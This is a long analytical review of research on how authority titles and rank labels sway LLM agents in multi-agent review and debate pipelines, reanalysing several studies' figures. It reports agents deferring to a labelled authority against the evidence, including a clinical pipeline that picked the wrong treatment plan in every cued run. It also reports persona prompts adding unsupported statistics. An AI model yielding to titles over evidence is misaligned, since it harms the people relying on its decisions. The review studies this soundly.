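Huang and colleagues give a formal definition of what they call authority deference bias. Several agents each report a recommended action, some evidence and a label that is 1 for an authority and 0 otherwise. P(a | e) is the probability that action a is best given only the evidence e from all the agents. The factor ω(a; r) is the extra weight that action a receives because of who recommends it, and it depends on the full set of reports r. Excessive deference is possible when

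$$\arg\max_{a} P(a \mid e) \;\neq\; \arg\max_{a} \omega(a; r)\, P(a \mid e)$$

The left side is the action the evidence favours, and the right side is the action chosen once the labels are taken into account. The definition also requires that an authority recommended the chosen action and that this action is worse than the best one available.

Suppose the evidence gives plan A a probability of 0.7 and plan B a probability of 0.3, and a senior colleague recommends B. If the colleague's title triples the weight of B, the scores become 0.7 for A and 0.9 for B, so B wins. Any multiplier above 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, would have the same result. If the probability of A were 0.95, the multiplier would have to exceed 19. The same title can therefore change the answer in a close case but not in a clear one, which is one reason measured label effects differ so much between datasets.

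Taking logarithms turns the weight into an addition to the log-odds, which lets us roughly estimate ω from other people's experiments. For Llama 3.3 70B on BoolQ, nine wrong experts shifted the log-odds by 4.27 more than nine wrong language models did, which corresponds to a weight of about 70 for the word "experts" compared with "LLMs". This is only an analogy, because a model's token probabilities aren't the same as the probabilities in the formula. Huang and colleagues did not estimate ω.

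The study counted wrong decisions in a five-agent clinical pipeline. The guideline agent recommends plan A, the biased senior clinician recommends plan B, and the auditor and the summariser speak after both. In one condition, the instructions for these last two agents don't present the clinician as an authority. In the other, the instructions emphasise that the clinician "is highly experienced" and include a reminder that authorities can be wrong. No prompt tells an agent to follow the authority.

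The final treatment plan was B, the wrong one, in none of the 10 runs without the cue and in all 10 runs with it. The auditor and the summariser both chose A in every run without the cue and B in every run with it. Huang and colleagues call this a deterministic failure. Ten runs are too few to show that, since a pipeline that failed 75% of the time would still fail ten times in a row about once in eighteen attempts. But the difference between 0 and 10 out of 10 is far too large to be chance.

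The cause of the difference is less clear. Huang and colleagues put the cue in the auditor's and summariser's own instructions, and an agent may reasonably infer that a developer who mentions a colleague's experience there wants it to count. That makes the cue closer to "You answer to the senior reviewer" in an author's system prompt than to a label above an objection. The auditor also had little room for independent judgement, because its instructions limited it to checking for allergies, contraindications and dosing errors and told it not to add its own clinical reasoning. In the first condition, the clinician's own prompt still gave it a senior role and it still argued for plan B, but no agent followed it. Its seniority mattered only when the reading agents' instructions mentioned it.

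Huang and colleagues tested only one cue strength and always made the clinician wrong. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the effect varies with cue strength, or whether the same cue would lead to the correct decision when the senior clinician is right and the guideline agent is wrong. Its advantage over the two studies of hints is that the agents saw two competing recommendations with reasons.

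### Titles and track records on an argued message

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies debates between agents without titles, but one of its experiments varies labels. Its set-up is the closest of the four to a review. The model reads a question, its own previous response arguing for one answer, and a peer's response arguing for another, then gives an updated answer. A short description introduces the peer as "a tenured professor in this field" or as an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. This gives six descriptions, and a seventh version has none. All six have the same length in tokens (the units of text that a model processes), so length can't explain differences between their effects.

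Batra and colleagues measured the adoption margin, the log-odds of the peer's answer against the model's own previous answer. A positive change means the model moved toward the peer's answer. They tested three models of 8 to 10 billion parameters.

| Change in adoption margin | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor instead of ordinary member, record unknown | +0.077 | +0.011 | +0.793 |
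| Strong instead of poor record, ordinary member | +0.560 | +0.876 | +1.905 |
| Professor with a poor record instead of no description | −0.203 | −0.985 | −0.966 |
| Professor instead of ordinary member, both with a poor record | +0.010 | −0.383 | −0.097 |

Calling the peer a professor multiplied the odds that the model gave the peer's answer by 1.08 on Qwen, 1.01 on Llama and 2.2 on Gemma. A strong record had more influence than the title in every model, and a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description. When the peer had a poor record, adding the title had no effect on Qwen and slightly reduced the peer's influence on Llama and Gemma. Batra and colleagues claim that stated reliability matters more than credentials, but they don't conclude that models ignore credentials, because the title clearly mattered on Gemma.

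These title effects are much smaller than the rank effects in the multiple-choice experiments, even for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which appears in both. It answered 94% of the MedQA questions correctly with a physician's correct endorsement and 28% with a student's, yet the professor's title had little effect on it in Batra and colleagues' test. A likely reason is that the peer there gave an argument and the model could see its own earlier one, so the title was no longer its main evidence. The tasks and measures differ too much to be sure. Batra and colleagues tested both strong and weak arguments, but their headline figures average over the two, so they don't show whether the title matters more when the argument is weak.

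The experiment also has weaknesses as a test of reviewer titles. The description says "this agent is a tenured professor", which a model may well discount because language models don't hold tenure. "Senior reviewer" is a more believable title for an agent. The experiment measures changes in log-odds rather than a yield rate, and many of the benchmark's questions, such as moral dilemmas, have no right answer by which to tell good changes from bad ones. Like the hint experiments, it doesn't give the reader a rank relative to the source, whereas pairings of a senior and a junior agent do.

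Labeling a response as the model's own had a stronger effect than the professor's title. In a separate test, Batra and colleagues swapped the texts of two responses, without changing their wording, so that the peer's words appeared as the model's own most recent opinion and the model's words as the peer's. The label "own" moved the adoption margin toward the text that carried it by 0.749 on Qwen, 1.086 on Llama and 1.302 on Gemma. Moving that response to before or after the others changed the margin by at most 0.032. An author agent may therefore prefer its draft if the program presents it as the agent's own previous message. Pasting the draft into the prompt as an anonymous document could remove that preference and make the author easier to sway, whatever the reviewer's title.

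### Where a peer's message takes hold in the network

Batra and colleagues also examined when and where a peer's message changes the answer. In three-agent debates, they first stopped each agent right after it had read the other agents' messages, before it had written any reasoning, and forced it to choose an answer. They then compared that choice with the one the agent made when allowed to finish. Among agents that changed their answers, the forced choice matched the final one in 65% of cases on Qwen, 52% on Llama and 49% on Gemma.

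Agents that changed their minds while reflecting alone were much less settled at that point, with matches of 22%, 35% and 13%. On Qwen, the gap between debate and reflection remained when neutral filler replaced the agent's reasoning, but nearly closed when reasoning about an unrelated question replaced it. This suggests that in many cases the agent writes its explanation after deciding. An author agent that accepts an objection and gives good reasons may have decided before it wrote them, so its reasons are weak evidence about whether the title played a part.

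The content of the peer's message also mattered. Batra and colleagues split each message into its stated answer and its reasoning. On Qwen, the answer alone moved the adoption margin by 0.59 and the reasoning alone by 1.31, which is 69% of the two combined. On Gemma, the reasoning's share was 60%. A debating peer sends both an answer and reasoning, but the prompts used by Mammen and colleagues and by Bajaj and Tiganj contain only the answer, the part with the smaller effect.

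Batra and colleagues tested where the network picks up a peer's message by blocking attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens when it processes later ones. Blocking attention only at the final position, where the model chooses its answer, removed 20 to 30% of the peer's influence, even when they did it at every layer. Blocking it at all positions after the message removed all of the influence on Llama and Gemma and 80% on Qwen. Most of the influence must therefore pass through the tokens between the message and the final answer, which take in the message and carry it forward. The remaining 20% on Qwen is probably due to Qwen3.5-9B's recurrent layers, which carry information in a running state and aren't affected by blocking attention.

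The network uses the description of the source early. Batra and colleagues ran the model on a peer with a strong record and on one with a poor record, then copied the internal states for the description's words from the first run into the second. If later positions still needed to read those words, the answer would shift toward the first run. At layer 12 of 32, copying reproduced 24% of the difference between the runs on Qwen and 3% on Llama. By about the middle of the network, copying had no effect in any model, because later tokens had already absorbed the information. The experiment tested track records but did not test titles.

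A simple classifier could distinguish, from Qwen's internal state at the point of decision, whether the peer was labeled a professor or an ordinary member of the public. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the professor title changed Qwen's margin by only 0.077, so a title can be present in a model's internal state and have little influence on its answer.

To test whether the title has little influence only because it changes the model's internal state less than a track record does, Batra and colleagues rescaled the two changes to the same size and inserted them into the network. The track record still had 3.7 to 4.4 times the effect of the title on Qwen, about 14 times on Llama and 1.4 times on Gemma. Mammen and colleagues weakened their models' deference to experts by steering the models' internal states.

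### Model size and date

None of these experiments shows that larger or newer models defer less to titles. Mammen and colleagues did not analyse their results by model size or release date, but their MedQA table allows a rough look. I measure a title's effect as the gap between a model's accuracy when a student is wrong and its accuracy when a physician is wrong. The gap was largest in the smallest model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking (39 points), and only 11 points in the largest, Olmo-3.1-32B-Think. However, Olmo's accuracy was already so low that it could not fall much further. LLaMA-3.1-8B had the smallest gap, at 9 points, while the newer Phi-4-Reasoning had a gap of 37. Reasoning models did no better on the whole, and Mammen and colleagues describe them as comparably susceptible.

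The effect of the professor's title varied seventyfold among Batra and colleagues' three models, though all three are about the same size. Release date doesn't explain the variation either, since the oldest model, Llama-3.1-8B, had the smallest title effect, and the two newer ones had the middle and the largest. Training probably matters more than size, but three models are too few to show which part of training matters.

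Bajaj and Tiganj tested four models, including one with 70 billion parameters, but their figures for harmful conformity and switching pool all four. Two, Grok-3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are lightweight versions, and all four date from 2024 or 2025. Mammen and colleagues warn that frontier-scale models may respond to authority differently. A developer whose author agent runs on a current flagship model would need to repeat the test on that model, changing only the sender's title.

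## What a title does to the reviewer that carries it

Mammen and colleagues, and Bajaj and Tiganj, found that a title on the sender of a message can sway the agent that reads it. When the title is instead in the reviewer's own prompt, it can affect the author only by changing how the reviewer behaves. The reviewer may defend its view more firmly, or look for different faults and argue them differently.

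Choi and colleagues concluded from their debates that titles work mostly through the behavior of the agent that holds them. In their account, the titled agent keeps its position, and its partner, "General Public", is flexible enough to adopt that position. Their published figures support only part of that account.

### Nine titles and the 1959 definitions

In Choi and colleagues' summary, French and Raven define legitimate, referent and expert power by how the person being influenced sees the person influencing them. The theory therefore predicts that a title will influence the agent that reads it, but gives no reason to expect that it will change how the reviewer carrying it judges two texts.

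Choi and colleagues chose three titles for each type of power: Judge, Foreman and Management for legitimate power; Supervisor, Leader and Mentor for referent power; and Specialist, Expert and Attorney for expert power. Some of these titles could fit another type. A supervisor and a foreman both hold a formal position over other workers, but Choi and colleagues put Supervisor under referent power because they rely on research in which team members respected their supervisors and wanted to work the way they did.

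The rest of the prompt stayed the same under every title. It came from ChatEval's prompt for a member of the public, described as "interested in the story and looking for updates on the investigation". The agent titled "Judge" was therefore still prompted as a curious reader. The prompt also told every agent to think critically by itself.

### Twelve turns of free discussion

The agents discussed 80 pairs of texts from the FairEval dataset and 60 from Topical-Chat. At set points, each agent scored both texts out of ten, and neither agent could see the other's scores. The agent's verdict was the text it scored higher, or neutral if the scores were equal. General Public gave verdicts at turns 1, 4, 8 and 12, and the titled agent gave one only at turn 2, after its first message.

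The main measure is the share of the N items on which General Public's verdict at turn t matches that single verdict:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[S_{GP,i}^{(t)} = S_{Auth,i}^{(2)}\right]$$

A₁ is the agreement before General Public has read anything from its partner. Choi and colleagues count any rise above A₁ as authority bias. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for the amount expected by chance.

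With DeepSeek R1, agreement with "Leader" on FairEval rose from 81.3% at turn 1 to 96.3% at turn 4, and agreement with six of the nine titles reached 100% at some point on Topical-Chat. Agreement changed less with GPT-4o, rising from 62.5% to 71.3% for "Mentor" on FairEval. Most of the change came by turn 4, and later turns added little or reversed it. Choi and colleagues also tried QwQ, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mixtral but dropped them because the models gave repetitive responses in long conversations.

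Choi and colleagues report that referent and expert titles influenced General Public more than legitimate ones. For GPT-4o on FairEval, they give the average rise from turn 1 to turn 4 as 2.8 points for legitimate titles, 7.5 for referent and 7.2 for expert, but their results table has 1.7, 8.3 and 7.9. The next table shows the same averages for every model and dataset, and for the relabelled dialogues of the second experiment. Its last column is the rise in those dialogues when neither agent had a title.

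| Rise in agreement, turn 1 to turn 4 (points) | Legitimate | Referent | Expert | No title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free dialogue, GPT-4o, FairEval | 1.7 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| Free dialogue, GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | 10.0 | 18.3 | 14.4 | 3.3 |
| Free dialogue, DeepSeek R1, FairEval | 10.4 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 5.0 |
| Free dialogue, DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | 10.6 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| Fixed dialogue, GPT-4o, FairEval | 5.8 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
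| Fixed dialogue, GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | −0.6 | 16.1 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Fixed dialogue, DeepSeek R1, FairEval | 10.8 | 15.4 | 15.8 | 5.0 |
| Fixed dialogue, DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | 9.4 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 5.0 |

Legitimate titles had the smallest rise in four of the eight rows and the largest in two. One item equals 1.25 points on FairEval and 1.7 on Topical-Chat, so many of the gaps between groups amount to one or two items per title. The ranking of the three types of power looks too unstable to base a design on.

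A bigger problem is that agreement also rose when neither agent had a title (last column), and for GPT-4o on FairEval it rose about as much as with a title. Under Choi and colleagues' definition, that rise would count as authority bias between two members of the public.

### Neutral verdicts

In the free dialogues, GPT-4o's titled agents called a tie on 12 to 45% of items, depending on the title and dataset, while DeepSeek's did so on at most 6%. On FairEval, the General Public agent matched none of the ties called by GPT-4o's titled agents at turn 4, but it matched 93 to 100% of their verdicts when they chose a side. Choi and colleagues conclude that a title has influence only when its holder takes a clear position.

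That is plausible, since a review that finds two versions equally good gives the author nothing to defer to. But the measure makes the result almost inevitable. General Public can match a tie only by giving both texts the same score, which it rarely did after a discussion. If a balanced message from "Expert" moved General Public's scores from 9 and 5 to 8 and 7, the measure would miss this large effect.

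### The same words under a new label

General Public gives its first verdict before its partner has said anything, so the partner's title can't affect that verdict. Apart from random variation between runs, any change in A₁ with the title must come from the titled agent's own verdict at turn 2. In the second experiment, A₁ for GPT-4o on FairEval was 91.3% when the second speaker had no title, 53.8% when its title was "Judge", and between 61.3% and 73.8% for the other eight titles.

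Choi and colleagues take this as the main evidence for their account. They argue that an untitled second speaker goes along with the message it has just read, while a titled one keeps its own view. On their account, agreement grows because only General Public, the untitled speaker, changes its view.

General Public's agreement with the untitled partner rose from 73 of the 80 items at turn 1 to 79 at turn 4, and its agreement with "Judge" rose from 43 to 50. The gains were nearly the same, at six and seven items, but the untitled pair could hardly have gained more. It had only seven items left to agree on, whereas the pair with a "Judge" had 37.

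In most of those 37 disagreements, "Judge" had called a tie. It did so on 31 of the 80 items, and General Public had called a tie on only three of these at turn 1. (The published percentages for these 31 items, 96.8 and 32.2, fit the totals only as 9.68 and 3.22.) On the 49 items where "Judge" chose a side, General Public already agreed on 40, and by turn 4 it agreed on all 49. The title "Judge" mainly made GPT-4o call ties, which is different from holding firm against a partner.

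Across all nine titles, ties account for 185 of the 252 initial disagreements on FairEval. How often a reviewer calls a tie does not follow the stereotype of its role. The reviewer titled "Judge" called the most ties on FairEval when the dialogue was fixed and the fewest when it wrote its own messages, and the one titled "Attorney" did the reverse.

On Topical-Chat, ties account for only 80 of GPT-4o's 253 initial disagreements. More often, the titled agent picked a side that General Public had not. That better fits the idea that the titled agent is more independent, although General Public often began with a tie of its own on this dataset. DeepSeek R1 is a cleaner test because it rarely called ties in the free dialogues.

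| Fixed dialogue | Agreement at turns 1 and 4, no title | Agreement at turns 1 and 4, average of nine titles | Initial disagreements gone by turn 4, no title | Initial disagreements gone by turn 4, nine titles together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FairEval | 91.3%, 98.8% | 65.0%, 70.4% | 6 of 7 | 39 of 252 |
| GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | 71.7%, 75.0% | 53.1%, 61.7% | 2 of 17 | 46 of 253 |
| DeepSeek R1, FairEval | 93.8%, 98.8% | 84.2%, 98.2% | 4 of 5 | 101 of 114 |
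| DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | 86.7%, 91.7% | 88.0%, 97.0% | 3 of 8 | 49 of 65 |

(The GPT-4o averages include corrected values for "Management", whose cells are in the wrong columns of the published table.)

With DeepSeek on FairEval, titles lowered the starting agreement by almost ten points, as expected from Choi and colleagues' account. On Topical-Chat, titles did not lower it, and with seven of the nine titles it was at or above the untitled figure. Choi and colleagues, however, write that titles consistently produced markedly lower values.

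DeepSeek's General Public also gave way to its partner more than Choi and colleagues' account allows. The partner's verdict at turn 2 stays fixed, so each item of agreement gained between turns 1 and 4 means that General Public changed at least one verdict. With an untitled partner on FairEval, it changed between four and six verdicts, since it disagreed with the partner on five items at turn 1 and one at turn 4. With a titled partner, it changed at least eleven on average. The dialogue was word for word the same, so the label seems to have made General Public reconsider about twice as often. Each condition ran only once, but this is an effect on the agent reading the label, which Choi and colleagues say is not how the bias arises.

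### Whether the titled agent held its ground

Neither experiment measured persistence, because the titled agent gave its verdict only once. In the second experiment, the titled agent could not have persisted anyway, because an untitled agent had already written its lines. A direct test would also collect the titled agent's verdicts at turns 4, 8 and 12 and count how often they changed with and without the title.

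In the second experiment, the titled agent's verdict never appeared in the conversation, and the text came from an agent without a title. General Public therefore could not follow the titled agent's verdict where it differed from the text. The two agents probably converged because they read the same arguments and the label changed how each weighed them.

The results support the narrower claim that a title made a model less likely to give the same verdict as the agent before it, in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. Experiments that pair a senior agent with a junior one are consistent with this.

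Even this limited effect matters for a review loop. Suppose an author agent accepts 85% of objections whatever the reviewer's title. If the plain reviewer raises 5 objections over 80 drafts and the "senior" one raises 13, the author changes about 4 drafts in one case and 11 in the other. The yield rate is the same in both cases, so experimenters should also report the number of objections.

The texts had no right answer, so the extra disagreement may have been good or bad. Both models are also old. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, and newer models may change their positions less readily. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), debating agents ended with the option they had started with in 92.2 to 96.6% of cases across six settings. When the experimenters forced a peer to argue against an agent, the agent changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared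 with 6.4% in ordinary debates. One of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, endorsed its earlier wording less strongly after the forced argument. A current author agent might likewise soften its tone toward a reviewer without changing the draft.

### Whether an expert persona is more accurate

A reviewer's title might deserve its influence if it made the reviewer's objections more accurate. Most of the evidence concerns answering questions, and it is not very encouraging. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) tested personas in the system prompts of four families of models on 2,410 factual questions and found no improvement over a prompt without a persona. Picking the best persona for each question after the fact raised accuracy considerably, but automatic methods for choosing one in advance often did no better than picking at random.

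In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks with checkable answers. Telling a model that it was an expert in the task's field helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B benefited most. When told it was an expert in a fairly specific area, such as ancient history for a history question, it improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none. Gemma-2-27b, when given a very narrow specialism, got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many.

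Irrelevant details did more damage. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models a name or a favourite colour, accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst cases. Role prompts in agent systems often contain such details, like the names "Alice" and "Bob" in MetaGPT. Whatever "senior" adds could easily be smaller than the effect of the name next to it.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with the longest. In one example, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it counted 36 outcomes, ruled out the one that totals 2, and answered 35/36, but as a mathematics expert it wrongly counted 9 outcomes.

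Personas did help with tone, format and refusing unsafe requests. When another model scored answers to open-ended questions, personas raised extraction scores by 0.65 points and lowered coding scores by 0.65. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona makes a model focus on following instructions and weakens its recall of what it learned in pretraining. A reviewer needs both abilities, because it has to write objections in a usable form and know facts such as whether Python's integer division rounds down.

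They found, however, that every persona, even one from an unrelated field, improved the coding, reasoning and science answers of models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1. The extra text seems to have prompted more reasoning, and its content hardly mattered. An experimenter who compares a "senior reviewer" prompt with no role at all could therefore mistake the benefit of a longer prompt for the benefit of the title, so "You are a reviewer" is a better control.

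### What an expert prompt does to a critique

Role prompts change more when the task is writing a critique, which is more open-ended than choosing an answer. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real conversations in which users had given a model a role, removed the role from a copy of each request, and compared eight models' answers to both versions. One request, about predicting sepsis, included the words "as a data scientist". The answer to that version gave specific methods for imbalanced data and warned that aggressive fluids can be dangerous for patients with brain injuries, while the answer to the version without the role was a generic prediction pipeline.

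A judge model scored the answers against a checklist. Expert depth rose by 18 to 20 points on the four Qwen3.5 models and by 7.7 on GPT-5.4, but hardly changed on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. Factual correctness scores depended on which model judged the answers, so they don't show that the deeper answers were more often correct.

The drawbacks were clearer. Every model followed explicit instructions less well with a persona, and strict accuracy fell by 17 to 30 points. The instructions set things like word counts and forbidden words, and a program checked compliance, so the result doesn't depend on a judge. Compliance fell more for constraints on an answer's content than for constraints on its outer format. If the same holds for reviews, a "senior reviewer" told to report only failing cases might also comment on style and send the author agent more invalid objections.

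Answers with a persona also tended to contain slightly more unsupported specifics. In the largest Qwen model, 7.3% of responses with a persona failed the check for these, most often because they included statistics or named institutions that the prompt didn't support. Ji and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to longer, more elaborate answers. Such details could be a particular problem in a review, because an invented figure makes a wrong objection look researched, and the author agent may be unable to verify it.

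In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) had Gemma3-27B review papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and compared its reviews with those of the human reviewers. For 600 papers they also used an "expert" prompt that stressed the importance of the problem, the match between claims and evidence, other possible explanations and robustness. They scored how fully each criticism was argued on a scale from 1 to 5. A bare claim scored 1, a claim with evidence scored 2, one that also gave a reason linking the evidence to the claim scored 3, and one that also dealt with counterarguments scored 5.

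| Average per paper, 600 papers | Human reviewers | Ordinary prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of argument (1 to 5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Share of criticisms about concepts, contribution or limits | 44.6% | 37.7% | 40.6% |
| Share of questions that guide a revision | 43.7% | 36.4% | 30.7% |

The expert prompt made criticisms much more elaborate, shifted their topics only slightly toward human priorities, and made the questions less useful for revising a paper. It also produced fewer criticisms, about 7.6 weaknesses per paper against 13.5 for the ordinary prompt over the whole set of 11,560 papers. Gemma itself labelled the arguments, and its labels for whether a criticism gave reasons agreed only weakly with a human check (kappa 0.31), so the size of the increase in elaboration is uncertain.

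Yang and colleagues did not measure whether the criticisms were correct. Batra and colleagues found that a peer's reasoning moved Qwen more than the peer's stated answer did. If an expert prompt makes a reviewer give more reasoning without making it more accurate, an author agent could yield more often to valid and invalid objections alike. Yang and colleagues' prompt also named the concerns to look for, so a title alone might have much less effect.

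Studies of code review come closest to testing the "senior reviewer" label. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) added a persona and project information to a basic prompt for finding security defects. Most models' scores changed little, and some fell on both the Python and the C/C++ data. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) used a prompt that began "You are a senior software engineer and expert in" the relevant language, followed by instructions. The researchers judged reviews from this combination better than those from the persona or the instructions alone, and software engineers liked them for being concise and well organised. Those qualities help a reader, but they don't show that the reviews found more real bugs.

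In a 2026 post, the blogger clementzach compared how well small models from OpenAI and Google detected bugs with a "cautious" or a "creative" reviewer persona, using Python problems that come with tests. Neither persona has a rank. The creative persona had about 19% higher odds of detecting a bug, but the share of programs still wrong after review and repair did not change. The blogger calls the effect on detection substantial in one place and too small to measure in another.

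Bansal compared detailed reviewing instructions, modelled on schools of philosophy, with the plain prompt "expert code reviewer". In the 34 pull requests reviewed both ways, the plain prompt missed 51% of the findings from the detailed instructions. Detailed guidance evidently changes what a reviewer notices. But the study can't show what the title contributes, because no condition omitted the word "expert" and Bansal alone judged whether the findings were correct.

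A title could change what a reviewer writes or how the author agent responds, and an experiment could separate the two effects. The same model would review the same drafts as "reviewer" and as "senior reviewer", and tests would show which objections were valid. The author agent would then receive each objection twice, once under each title. If how often it yielded depended on the title in the reviewer's prompt, the title would be affecting what the reviewer writes. If it depended on the title shown with the objection, the title would be affecting how the author agent responds.

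## What happens when agents are ranked as senior and junior

Developers can also tell both agents that the author agent is the junior developer and the reviewer agent is the senior one. If the author agent then gives in more often than the reviewer, its low rank may have made it more likely to change its work, or the reviewer's high rank may have made the reviewer less likely to drop an objection. Choi and colleagues' debates could not separate these explanations, but an experiment can if both agents may change their answers and some pairs have equal ranks.

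### Expectation states theory

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues developed expectation states theory to explain why some members of a small group working on a shared task soon speak more and have more influence, even when they all start as equals. Members' rank tends to follow characteristics such as gender, race or occupation, whether or not these characteristics matter to the task.

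The theory attributes this to performance expectations, which are guesses about how useful each person's contributions will be. When a group expects more of a member, it gives that member more chances to speak and receives the same suggestion more favorably. That success seems to confirm the expectation. The effect depends on what the group expects of one person relative to another, so rank should lead the junior to trust its partner more and the senior to trust itself more.

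In 1972, Berger and colleagues tested how rank affects deference in pairs of Air Force enlisted personnel. They seated the partners apart and falsely told each one that the other held a different rank. Each person judged whether a rectangle contained more black or more white, a question designed to be close to a coin toss, then learned the partner's choice and made a final one. The instructions stressed that taking advice was legitimate and that only the final answer mattered. The researchers measured how often people kept their first choice when the partner disagreed. The theory predicted that people would do so less often with a partner they believed to be of higher rank.

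### From rectangles to film reviews

In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a master's thesis at Columbia University, Barkett (2026) replaced the people with language models and the rectangles with film reviews. In each trial, two fresh model instances read the same IMDB review and rated its sentiment from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). The program then introduced the agents to each other, showed them both ratings, and asked each for a final rating. As in 1972, the last prompt told the agents that it was legitimate to consider their partner's judgment and that changing their minds did not matter.

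The agents received their ranks in system prompts before their first rating. One was the "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee". Under these prompts, the senior's assessments "carry the most weight", and the junior should give the senior's judgment "significant weight". In the baseline, both agents had the same description, which gave them moderate and equal standing.

In a pilot without that extra wording, Barkett described the agents only by their credentials and expertise, much as studies of humans do, and the two agents' deference rates differed by just 6 points (p = .23). Batra and colleagues likewise found that a professor's title had little effect on two of their three models. The large effects below therefore come from combining a title with an instruction to respect it, rather than from just adding the word "senior" to a reviewer's name.

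Barkett counts a trial as deference if the final rating moves toward the partner's first rating by more than 0.01. The table gives the share of trials in which each agent deferred, with about 500 trials per condition. (The method section gives 50, but the results consistently use the larger number.)

| Pair | Ranks | GPT-4.1-nano defers | Its partner defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
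| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | One senior, partner junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | None given | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4.1-nano senior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-3.5-turbo senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

### Why rank seems to stiffen the senior

With two copies of the same model, rank appears to change how both agents behave. The senior deferred 18 points less often than an agent of equal rank, and the junior 15 points more often. Expectation states theory predicts both changes.

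In the mixed pair, only GPT-4.1-nano responded to rank. Its deference fell from 75.7% to 37.1% when it was the senior and hardly changed when it was the junior. GPT-3.5-turbo, the weaker and older model, deferred in 74 to 78% of trials whatever its rank. So the 40-point gap in deference between a strong senior and a weak junior came entirely from the senior. Barkett concludes that a high rank makes a model more confident in its first answer, but a low rank does little to make it more compliant.

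Barkett also concludes that capability outweighs rank because the models have some implicit sense of which one is stronger, so the weaker one defers even when given a false title. The data fit this poorly. GPT-4.1-nano deferred far more often to the weaker model (75.7%) than to a copy of itself (42.5%), although it should have had less reason to. Each agent also saw only a single number between 0 and 1 from its partner, so it is hard to see how either could have recognised a stronger one.

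A simpler explanation is that the two models disagreed more often. An agent can only move toward its partner if their first ratings differ, but the deference rate counts every trial, including those in which the ratings matched. The rate is therefore a product:

$$\text{deference rate} = \text{share of trials with a disagreement} \times \text{share of disagreements in which the agent moves}$$

Two copies of one model will give a review the same rating more often than two different models will. A deference rate calculated over all reviews would therefore be higher for the two different models, even if agents in both pairs gave way in the same share of disagreements. Berger and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at disagreements.

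The published confidence intervals suggest that this happened. With two copies of equal rank, their deference rates differed by 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.0. If the copies had moved independently, 500 trials would have given an interval of about 6 points on either side. The published interval is much narrower, which means that the two copies nearly always moved in the same trials, and one moved without the other in only about 2% of trials. The same holds for the mixed pair at equal rank. Most likely, both agents moved whenever their ratings differed and neither moved when the ratings matched. If so, the ratings differed in roughly 44% of trials with two copies and 78% with two models, and the effect that Barkett attributes to capability is mostly a difference in how often the agents disagreed.

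The junior's deference rose from 44% to 59%, but its system prompt already differed from the senior's when the two agents gave their first ratings. The different prompts probably made the agents disagree more often, which would raise the junior's rate even if it was no readier to give way. The senior's behavior did change. The junior moved in 59.2% of trials, so the ratings must have differed in at least that many, which means the senior moved in at most 41% of the disagreements. The same calculation gives at most 48% for GPT-4.1-nano as the senior in the mixed pair, whereas at equal rank it seems to have moved in nearly all disagreements.

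This is a reconstruction from summary figures. Barkett logged every response, so anyone with the logs could count the disagreements directly. If the reconstruction is right, it supports the claim that a high rank makes the senior agent less willing to give way. It weakens the claim that a low rank has no effect, because an agent that already gives way in almost every disagreement can't give way much more. An author agent that normally accepts half of its reviewer's objections could become more compliant when its prompt calls it a junior.

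It is unclear why GPT-3.5-turbo did not hold its position more firmly as the senior. It may have recognised that it was the weaker partner, or it may simply respond less to a rank in its system prompt. Pairing two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo and labelling one senior would help to decide between these explanations, but the experiment did not include such a pair.

Barkett also suggests that language models, unlike people, do not carry status over from one domain to an unrelated one. The experiment could not test this because every rank in it concerned skill at the task itself. The study was also limited to two small OpenAI models and one subjective task, and the agents exchanged numbers without giving reasons. Although the reviews are labeled as positive or negative, Barkett does not report whether the final ratings were more accurate than the first ones. Berger's experiment, like Asch's, was probably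 in the models' training data, which Barkett acknowledges.

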